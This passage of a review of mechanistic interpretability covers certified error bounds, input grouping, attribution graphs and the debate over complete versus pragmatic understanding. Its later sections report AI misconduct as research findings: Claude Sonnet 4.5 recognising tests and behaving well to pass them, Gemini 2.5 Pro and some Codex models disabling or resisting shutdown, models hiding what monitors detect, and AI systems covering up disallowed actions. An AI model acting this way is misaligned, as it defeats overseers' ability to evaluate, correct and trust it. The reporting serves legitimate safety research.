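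They found that the first layer collects the two parts of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons then test the formula with different choices of values, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. They described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler version, a neuron is active if any choice on its list makes the formula true. The other version uses decision trees, in which a successful choice can also make a neuron less active.

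| Explanation up to this step | State doesn't match (axiom 1) | Output changes (axiom 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Testing choices, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Testing choices, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The percentages are upper limits with 95 per cent confidence. For example, the first layer's state matched on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas. If the true failure rate were 0.004 per cent, a sample this large would contain no failures only about 5 per cent of the time.

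The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the output better. A mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the output, because another active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable". A test that compares only outputs, as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) usually does, could therefore give the less accurate description a higher score.

The axioms also leave the researcher some freedom. Palumbo and colleagues had to translate "active" into an activation of 2, although they counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without the higher value, replacing the steps changed the output for up to 25 per cent of formulas. They also tested a published explanation of modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated two states as equal if they had the same later effect, but one step failed for every input when they compared values rounded to one decimal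 place.

### Error bounds that survive early stopping

For large models, a statistical bound is often the only practical option. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. If a researcher runs *n* independent swaps, a standard bound puts the true IIA, with 95 per cent confidence, within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

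of the measured value. For 2,000 swaps, this is 3.0 percentage points.

That bound holds only if the researcher fixes *n* in advance. Someone who checks the score after every 100 swaps and stops when it looks good has many chances to be lucky. Asiaee therefore divides the 5 per cent risk of error among all possible stopping points, using

$$\delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

in place of 0.05 after swap *n*. These risks add up to 0.05 over all *n*, so the bound stays valid whenever the researcher stops. The price is a wider margin, which is 7.0 points after 2,000 swaps.

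A second method recovers most of this loss when the results vary little. For every possible value of the IIA, the program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against that value on each swap. If the value is right, the bets are fair, so the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The program rules out any value whose stake does reach 20. On GPT-2-small's task with two names, this method reduced the margin after 2,000 prompts from 7.0 points to about 0.5. The method needed 102 prompts to certify that a circuit of 13 attention heads restores at least 90 per cent of the performance on average.

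The result still depends on the interventions. Asiaee tested a reduced version of a digit classifier that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the IIA was 99 per cent, and 64 swaps were enough to certify that it was above 90 per cent. When the chance was 50 per cent, the IIA was only 69 per cent. A certificate for the first test does not cover the second, and no certificate can show that the researcher has chosen the right test.

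To apply such a bound to a well-interpreted group, researchers need new inputs, because they chose the original ones for passing the test. They also can't treat all pairs as independent, because pairs share prompts. In a set of 512 prompts, each prompt appears in 511 of the 130,816 pairs. A safe bound counts only the 256 pairs that researchers can form without reusing a prompt, which gives a margin of 8.5 points. Counting every pair as independent would give 0.4 points for a fixed sample.

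### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Inputs covered | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | All inputs of a small task | A minimum accuracy for the network |
| Verified circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Every point near chosen images | The circuit's output stays close to the network's |
| Verified SAEs (Ladner and Althoff) | A set of activations near chosen sentences, one layer at a time | A maximum reconstruction error |
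| Axioms (Palumbo and colleagues) | A stated distribution of inputs | A maximum failure rate for each step, with 95% confidence |
| Certified IIA (Asiaee) | Stated distributions of inputs and interventions | A range for the average score, with 95% confidence |
| Interchangeability graph (Li and colleagues) | The sampled pairs | Nothing beyond those pairs |

A guarantee about an average can hide a small group of inputs for which the explanation always fails. Suppose a hypothesis fails in every swap that involves one kind of input and works otherwise. If 1 in 200 inputs is of this kind, about 1 per cent of pairs contain one, so the IIA is still about 99 per cent. Verification would find any such inputs in the set it covers, but so far it works only for small networks or single layers.

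Dividing the inputs helps here, because researchers can certify the score separately for each group they know about. To keep the total risk of error at 5 per cent across ten groups, they allow each group a risk of 0.5 per cent, which makes the margin for a given number of swaps only 27 per cent wider. The larger drawback is that each group needs its own swaps, so ten groups need ten times as many.

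## Scaling from small tasks to large models

Certifying a score for each of ten groups takes ten times as many swaps as for one, but this is among the less demanding parts of the work. Researchers also have to find the groups, choose a site in the network, work out what the results mean and find a way to study behaviour that extends over many tokens. The effort required for these steps grows at different rates as models and tasks get larger. Grouping the inputs makes some steps easier and others harder.

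### Testing every pair of inputs

An interchangeability graph needs swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. For *n* inputs, that makes *n*(*n* − 1) swaps for each variable and each site:

| Inputs | Swaps |
|---|---|
| 512 | 261,632 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| 100,000 | about 10 billion |

A swap can take much less compute than a full run of the model. In their entity-binding experiment with 512 prompts, Li and colleagues replaced only the last token's vector, at layer 15 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier tokens' vectors don't depend on later tokens, so a program that has saved the base run needs to recompute only the last token's vectors in the remaining layers. But the number of swaps still grows with the square of the number of inputs.

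Researchers who only want to know a graph's density can test a random sample of pairs. By testing 2,000 pairs, which takes 4,000 swaps, they could measure a density of 24 per cent to within about 2 percentage points, however many inputs there are. They could not find the groups this way, because with 10,000 inputs, most would not appear in any of the 2,000 pairs.

A better way to reduce the number of swaps is to build the full graph for a small sample and then assign the remaining inputs to the groups in that graph. For 10,000 inputs, a researcher could test all pairs among 512 of them, run the model once on each of the other 9,488 to collect features for a classifier, and check the result with 4,000 more swaps. This takes about 275,000 runs, roughly 360 times fewer than building the full graph for all 10,000 inputs.

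Instead of using a classifier, the researcher could also swap each new input with 20 members of the well-interpreted group, which takes about 380,000 swaps in total. At the success rates estimated earlier for entity binding, a prompt about an outer position would have edges to about 16 of the 20 members, and a prompt about a middle position would have edges to about 4. This would work even if nobody could say what the members of the group have in common.

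Both shortcuts find only groups that are common in the sample, which seriously limits their use for explaining rare behaviour. A group that makes up 1 per cent of all inputs would have about five members among 512, fewer than the seven or eight in cliques that arise by chance at a density of 24 per cent. To get 50 members, a researcher would need 5,000 inputs and about 25 million swaps. A group half as common would require four times as many swaps.

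Other ways of grouping inputs avoid this growth. Rai and colleagues score the edges for each prompt separately before clustering, so the number of model runs grows only linearly with the number of prompts. But their groups don't come from testing a hypothesis.

### Searching for the right site

Before building the graph, researchers need an alignment map, and they may have to search many sites to find it. In the logic task, the prompt has 82 tokens and GPT-2-small has 12 layers, which gives 984 possible sites for each variable, one for each token at each layer. Li and colleagues train a separate rotation for every site they consider. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 10,000 tokens would have 320,000 sites.

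Each variable in the logic task is either true or false, so a single direction can carry it. The number of dimensions needed for the language of a city is not obvious, so Li and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. Trying all four sizes at each of the model's 32 layers would take 128 training runs, even for a single token, so they tested widely spaced layers first, then looked more closely at the promising ones and settled on layer 14. This saves time, but it can miss a variable that the network carries in the same form for only a layer or two.

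Boundless DAS, an earlier variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), removes the need to choose how many coordinates to swap. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used it in 2023 to look for causal mechanisms in Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. Ordinary DAS rotates the activations and then swaps a fixed number of coordinates, whereas Boundless DAS learns where to put the boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates. Coordinates near the boundary can be partly swapped, so it can move gradually during training. One run can therefore replace the four runs for different sizes, but researchers still have to choose the layer, the token and the hypothesis.

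A wide search also makes lucky results more likely. Suppose a researcher scores 984 sites on 256 swaps each, in a task where guessing is right half the time. Even if none carried the variable, the best site would score about 60 per cent. The researcher has to test the chosen site on new swaps to remove this bias.

### From one token to a long run

Swaps are easiest to score when the answer is a single token, because the experimenter has only one prediction to check. They are harder to score for AI agents, which act over many steps, because each action changes the input to the next.

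Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied the standard interpretability tools to an LLM agent. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had up to ten steps to complete each task on a live website. At each step it had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page, but it often invented one instead. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, for example, it tried to type into a search field that wasn't on the list. Of the 2,071 actions in 300 runs, 32.6 per cent were invented.

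These failures were fairly easy to predict. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it would score a random invented action above a random valid one 80 per cent of the time. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, also prevented many failures. Steering along a probe's direction turned 85 per cent of the invented actions into valid ones and 7 per cent of the valid actions into invented ones. If these rates held for all steps, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6 to about 10 per cent. However, a valid action can still be useless for the task, because it only has to be on the list.

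The failures were much harder to explain, because no small set of components seems to be responsible for them. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened some attention heads and weakened some MLP blocks, but the best combination fixed only 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. When they amplified one MLP block tenfold, the model produced garbled text rather than the plausible but nonexistent search fields seen in its natural failures.

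Activation patching showed that the list of actions matters, but it did not show which properties of the list matter. Unlike the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a list of page elements has no single word to exchange. In about half of the valid cases, the agent had also used the same element in an earlier step. It could then recover the element from its history, so corrupting the list often left its choice unchanged.

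This last result is a good argument for grouping, since averaging over all steps would mix two sources of information. But an interchangeability graph would be hard to build here because two steps usually come from different pages with different lists, so it's unclear what a hypothesis should predict after a swap. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by removing the chosen action from the list. The model then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

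Longer outputs also multiply the computation needed. If each swap had to continue for ten actions of 50 tokens, the model would have to generate about 131 million tokens for a graph of 512 inputs, and the websites might change before it finished.

Explanations of agents may also depend on details of the setup. Steering lost much of its effect when the experimenters presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, so a well-interpreted group of steps might cover only one way of formatting the prompt. Features from an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) were mostly unrelated to the failures, possibly because the SAE had been trained on ordinary text and not on agents' runs.

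### Attribution graphs

Computing power gets cheaper, but a person can read only so many results. Attribution graphs illustrate this problem well because they need no hypothesis in advance and work on a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP blocks.
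2. For a single prompt, they replaced the MLP blocks with the transcoder and kept the attention patterns from the original run. They added error terms to make up for what the transcoder missed.
3. A program calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then removed the features and connections that matter least.
4. A person read texts that activate the remaining features, named the features and merged related ones into groups called supernodes.
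5. They suppressed or exchanged supernodes in the original model to test what the graph predicted.

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, develops the method on a smaller model with 18 layers.

For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does use the intermediate step, alongside a shortcut. They found several pathways in almost every prompt they investigated, so sorting prompts by mechanism would often fail to separate the mechanisms.

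Each graph explains only one prompt because attention patterns and error terms change with the input. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published examples a biased sample. When the method worked, a trained person usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, graphs for 512 prompts would take one person three to six months of full-time work and give a satisfying account of about 128 of them.

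In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a free library that produces such graphs for models with public weights, and an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Other researchers have since focused on the fourth step, in which a person names and merges the features.

### Automatic labels

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this step for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they calculate which input tokens account for its activation and which possible next words it makes more or less likely. They then compare two neurons by

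$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where *a* is the similarity of their input tokens and *b* the similarity of their effects on the output. Negative similarities count as zero. If two neurons respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but have different effects (*b* = 0.1), *S* is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. The full method averages *S* over many prompts and then clusters the neurons.

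One language model describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's inputs and effects. For eight groups from the task about state capitals, the predicted inputs had an average correlation with the real values of 0.774 using automatic descriptions and 0.779 using descriptions written by people. For effects on the output, the correlations were 0.812 with automatic descriptions and 0.648 with human ones. The comparison may favour the automatic descriptions, because the program keeps the best-scoring of several attempts. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

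Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They give GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, descriptions of the features in a graph and ask it to sort the features into named groups. This costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. At $0.60 each, 512 graphs would cost around $300.

The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions that require one, such as identifying a state before naming its capital. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, so they contribute to the model's answers. However, the test was fairly easy because researchers already knew what to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

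Patel and colleagues also looked for interesting mechanisms in ordinary text. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and reviewed the ten most promising by hand, of which two were interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many river-related features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model later continued with "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so it's unclear how many interesting ones GPT-5.4 missed.

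These programs group the parts of a network, which makes each graph easier to read. They don't group its inputs, so every prompt still has its own graph. To explain many prompts at once, researchers also have to know which prompts belong together.

### Clustering ordinary text

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that models learn many separate skills, called quanta, and that larger models learn more of them. The paper also tries to sort ordinary text by how a language model processes it.

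For each token to be predicted, they calculated the gradient of the model's loss, a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each weight. If the model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The measure of similarity is

$$\text{similarity}(i, j) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}\right)$$

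where *g<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>* are the two gradients. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.

Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with at least 90 per cent probability, excluding most of those it could copy from earlier in the text. They sorted these tokens into 400 clusters.

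"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports that "many, though not all" clusters were coherent, but gives no percentage. In most clusters, the model predicts the same token each time, usually for the same reason. A few are more abstract, such as one where the model continues a numbered sequence. The paper describes its clustering method as neither very principled nor scalable. Comparing 10,000 gradients of 19 million numbers each involves 190 billion numbers, and a larger model would need more.

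In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built on this work with the largest attempt so far at grouping inputs. They clustered up to 100,000 tokens of text using the same Pythia model. To make this possible, they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves similarities. They also replaced spectral clustering, which compares all pairs, with k-means, which needs less computation. In other versions, they clustered by the model's activations or the effects of SAE features instead of gradients.

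They then found a circuit for each cluster. A program estimated how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the probability of the right token, averaged this over the cluster, and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. This produced thousands of circuits with hardly any human involvement.

Marks and colleagues did not measure how good the clusters were, and call doing so an important open problem. They examined two clusters in detail. Both looked coherent but combined several mechanisms, though two clusters are too few to estimate how common this is. In one, the model always predicts "to" before a verb, using one mechanism after words such as "asked" ("are asked to") and another after an object ("direct the user to"). In the other, the model continues numbered lists by combining features that can increase any number with features that recognise one specific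 pattern, such as a repeated word followed by 3.

Someone still has to interpret the circuits, and this seems to get harder as models grow. For subject–verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues kept the circuits small enough to label by hand. Reaching a faithfulness of 0.21 took 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, and at that score both circuits leave most of the behaviour unexplained. The thousands of circuits from the clusters have no labels.

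### How many groups a model might need

Even if every cluster were perfect, ordinary text might require a huge number of them. According to Michaud and colleagues' theory, how often a model uses a skill falls with the skill's rank in a power law:

$$\text{frequency of skill } k \ \propto\ \frac{1}{k^{1.083}}$$

The exponent comes from how quickly the prediction error of Pythia models falls with size. If the number of skills is unlimited, the thousand most common would account for only 46 per cent of predictions, and the million most common for about 70 per cent.

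The true numbers could be very different. Estimating the exponent from the cluster sizes gives about 1.24, which would raise the share of the first thousand skills to 83 per cent. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more. In an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, the same method gave about 1.1 when the true exponent was 1.4.

The theory also assumes that models learn separate skills. For most tokens, predictions improve gradually over several model sizes, which Michaud and colleagues take as a sign that several skills contribute to each one. Clustering assigns every token to a single skill, which they say is probably unrealistic. Arithmetic poses the same difficulty, because language models seem to combine many simple rules for each sum.

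### What AI agents can take over

If a model needs thousands of groups, people can't write a hypothesis for each, so AI agents would have to do much of this work. Results on attribution graphs show that agents are already good at labelling, but they are less reliable at the steps that follow.

In Khan and colleagues' benchmark, the stronger agents more often failed at testing an explanation than at proposing one, even though the networks were small and researchers had already located the circuits. An agent explaining thousands of clusters in a large model would have neither advantage.

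Agents may improve quickly, since their results depend on the general ability of the underlying models. Checking their work is the harder problem. Language models can produce plausible labels for almost anything, so a plausible label does not show that a group has been explained. Swaps help because they test an explanation by its predictions, whoever proposed it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat automated interpretability as one of six research directions and propose guardrails for it.

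### What grouping saves and what it costs

| Cost | Effect of grouping the inputs | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | Much higher if every pair needs a test | All pairs of 512 prompts in Gemma-2-2B |
| Search for sites | No lower, and higher if groups use different sites | Mostly one variable at a time, in models with up to 8 billion weights |
| Long runs | Unknown | Short answers only |
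| Human labour | Lower if each group has one mechanism | Thousands of unlabelled circuits in the smallest Pythia model |

Explaining whole groups mainly saves human labour, because no one has to explain each member separately. With 10,000 tokens in 400 clusters, this would reduce the number of explanations by a factor of 25. But the saving disappears if the clusters mix mechanisms, because someone then has to separate the mechanisms in each cluster.

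Clustering by gradients is practical for 100,000 inputs, but it doesn't test any hypothesis. Interchange tests are more informative, but testing all pairs of 100,000 inputs would take 10 billion swaps. A researcher could cluster the inputs first, then test a hypothesis on a few pairs from each cluster. With 1,000 clusters and 50 pairs from each, swapping in both directions would take 100,000 swaps. Clusters that fail could go through the full procedure of Li and colleagues, which takes 9,900 swaps for a cluster of 100.

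This would still require a hypothesis and an alignment map for every cluster. So far, researchers have used groups to build a hypothesis step by step only in the logic task, where they knew the formula. In the larger models, the groups showed where a hypothesis failed but didn't lead Li and colleagues to a better one.

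## Whether complete explanation is the right goal

Explaining every group of inputs in a large model would take far more work than anyone has managed, and researchers disagree about whether to try. Some want to recover the whole algorithm that a network runs, while others want to understand only as much as a particular problem requires. An explanation that covers a third of a model's behaviour is mostly a failure by the first standard, but it may be enough by the second if it includes the behaviour someone is worried about.

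### The case for solving practical problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why they gave this up. Their priority is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and they favour research that produces useful results within about ten years.

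Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what the developers intend) had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests. But the model had become much better at detecting tests, and took the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts to find a direction that represents being tested. When the team subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

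Lindsey's team had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, so Nanda and colleagues conclude that useful work doesn't require deep understanding. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat a single direction, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

Nanda and colleagues recommend checking every project against a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that indicates progress towards a larger goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, for example, one team could train a known aim into a model and see whether another team can discover it. But a poor proxy task can mislead researchers. A lie detector might pass a test by picking up explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly.

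They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its activations.

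Complete reverse engineering, by contrast, still seems far out of reach to them. Features may be in superposition, even across layers. Current models hold long conversations and use tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. SAE reconstructions have large errors that show no sign of going away, and when an experimenter removes one component, others may compensate and obscure what it did. Cammarata's essay, published ten months later, disputes the point about superposition, and analyzing neurons directly avoids reconstruction error. But neither point makes long conversations and tool use easier to explain, or stops components from compensating for one another.

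One commenter objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, citing Newton's and Darwin's as examples. Nanda and colleagues partly accept this. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity, and they regard ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, but they expect that its appeal will draw too many people.

### What sparse autoencoders failed to do

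The DeepMind team's experience with SAEs contributed to the change. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Nanda and colleagues now think this taught them little, because nobody knew how much a slightly lower reconstruction error mattered.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the same team, then tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They added jailbreaks (texts designed to get around a model's safety training) to some harmful prompts. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They trained classifiers on Gemma-2 9B's activations on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks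 and disguises.

An ordinary linear probe on the full activations handled the unfamiliar prompts better than classifiers that used only a few SAE features, with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers had expected the reverse, since a classifier with few features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. Combining about 20 features worked well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

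SAEs also lose some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction scored lower than one trained on the real activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The experiment doesn't show why the SAEs did worse. They may have missed the concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no single concept of this kind. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAEs, because they had helped expose a flaw in the training data. One of the best SAE features for separating the training prompts detected question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe could no longer rely on them.

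Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This distinction could reconcile the results above, since harmful intent was a known concept and the question marks were a surprise. The DeepMind team holds a similar view and has made SAE research a lower priority without calling it useless.

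Reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide even for researchers who want to find a network's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose features they knew. Three accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

### The case for full understanding

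Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal defence of the older goal of understanding networks fully. Gao gives two main reasons for pursuing this goal.

The first is that outward behaviour often can't distinguish between hypotheses, for example about whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Gao compares relying on behaviour to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can expose several false assumptions at once.

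The second is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Researchers who don't know why a safety method works are like someone who fixes software by changing settings until it runs and can't predict when it will break again. If they know why the method works, they are more likely to notice when a new model no longer meets its conditions.

Gao also thinks that ambitious research can measure its progress. One test is to replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description and check whether the model still performs well. Another is to apply causal scrubbing, or a stricter method, to a whole circuit. But Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This discourages researchers from making their tests stricter, because their results will look less impressive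 than those in earlier papers.

Gao compares two circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for prompts about Mary and John has over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and leaves out the MLP blocks. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable, and Gao concedes that randomly chosen parts of them are much harder to interpret than the published circuits. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model of GPT-1's size, from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

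In the comments, one reader doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are well supported but not certain, the reader saw little reason to call the approach ambitious rather than pragmatic.

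### What Anthropic works on now

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year and that it now focuses more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

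One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly reason without putting it into words, while developers usually monitor a model by reading its outputs and chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor activations directly. The trend also limits one of the DeepMind team's favourite methods, reading the chain of thought, which is how the team explained Gemini's behaviour.

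Another reason is to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of its context influenced it. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

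Alongside monitoring and investigations, the team still does long-term basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction. Other groups, including Goodfire, still pursue the older programme of taking networks apart. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), Goodfire's work has attracted interest at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, paid particular attention to Cammarata's research during talks about a possible acquisition or partnership.

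One of Anthropic's newer tools can give a useful but incomplete understanding of a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

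Another tool groups activations for a purely practical purpose. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It does this by averaging, over many tokens, how small changes in activations affect later computation. Some tokens give very noisy results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that clusters the activations, fits each cluster separately, and combines the results with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. This version is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and using it doesn't require explaining what the clusters mean.

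### When partial understanding is enough

Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the claim it has to support:

| Claim | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|
| A test result is unreliable | An intervention that changes the result for the suspected reason |
| A method prevents most failures of a certain kind | Its success rate on new cases of that kind |
| A model has no hidden aim | An explanation of everything in the model that could produce one |

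The Sonnet 4.5 audit needed only the first kind of evidence. If subtracting the direction for being tested raises the rate of misbehaviour from 0 to 8 per cent, one shouldn't trust the 0. But the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave 8 per cent of the time in real use, because the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it causes some of what the auditors observed. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but think it's important to check. They also mention that several other directions stopped the model from talking about tests without making it blackmail more often. The measured rate therefore depends on the direction, and a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them.

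A useful check is to subtract directions of the same size for unrelated concepts. If doing so raises the rate just as much, the result has little to do with recognising tests.

For the second kind of claim, researchers can measure success without explaining it. Aghzal and colleagues did this when they steered their web agent, but the steering worked much less well once the format changed. Gao worries about this kind of brittleness, and an explanation might have helped the researchers predict it.

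The third kind of claim is the hardest for partial understanding to support. Nanda's view, as Robert Wiblin (2025) summarises it in introducing an interview, is that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. A simple calculation shows how much depends on those gaps. Suppose a tool never detects 10 per cent of concepts and detects each of the others 90 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. If a dangerous plan involves one concept that the model uses three times, the chance of missing it is

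$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.101$$

Nearly all of this comes from concepts the tool never detects, so watching the model for longer hardly helps. A second tool helps only if it detects some of those concepts.

The gaps may also grow. Another commenter on Gao's post points out that if developers train a model to avoid whatever a tool detects, the model may learn to hide it instead. The commenter thinks that deeper understanding would make hiding harder and help developers correct the underlying problem. That is plausible, but no current method explains a large model well enough to test it.

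One small-scale test of Gao's claim that understanding carries over to new models is to predict a new model's behaviour before experimenting on it. The evidence from entity binding is mixed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three mechanisms were a useful guide to newer models, but a researcher who expected Gemma-3 to rely mainly on position because Gemma-2 does would have been wrong. The DeepMind team's explanation of Gemini's behaviour had a similar limit. Clarifying the prompt always stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted.

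### Explanations with a stated range

An explanation that states which inputs it covers lies between the two positions. It doesn't attempt to explain everything, but unlike a steering direction that happens to work, it comes with a rule for when to rely on it. For instance, the positional explanation of Gemma-2-2B is a good guide to a question about the second of ten containers, but its predictions are unreliable for the sixth, where a researcher who knows the rule will look for another explanation.

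The usefulness of an explanation that covers only some inputs depends more on which inputs it covers than on how many. Someone investigating an incident has one run to explain, so an explanation that covers 1 per cent of inputs is enough if it covers that run. Someone monitoring a model doesn't know in advance which inputs will matter. If an explanation covers 95 per cent of 10,000 daily requests, the other 500 need a different check, and an attacker has good reason to send requests that the explanation doesn't cover.

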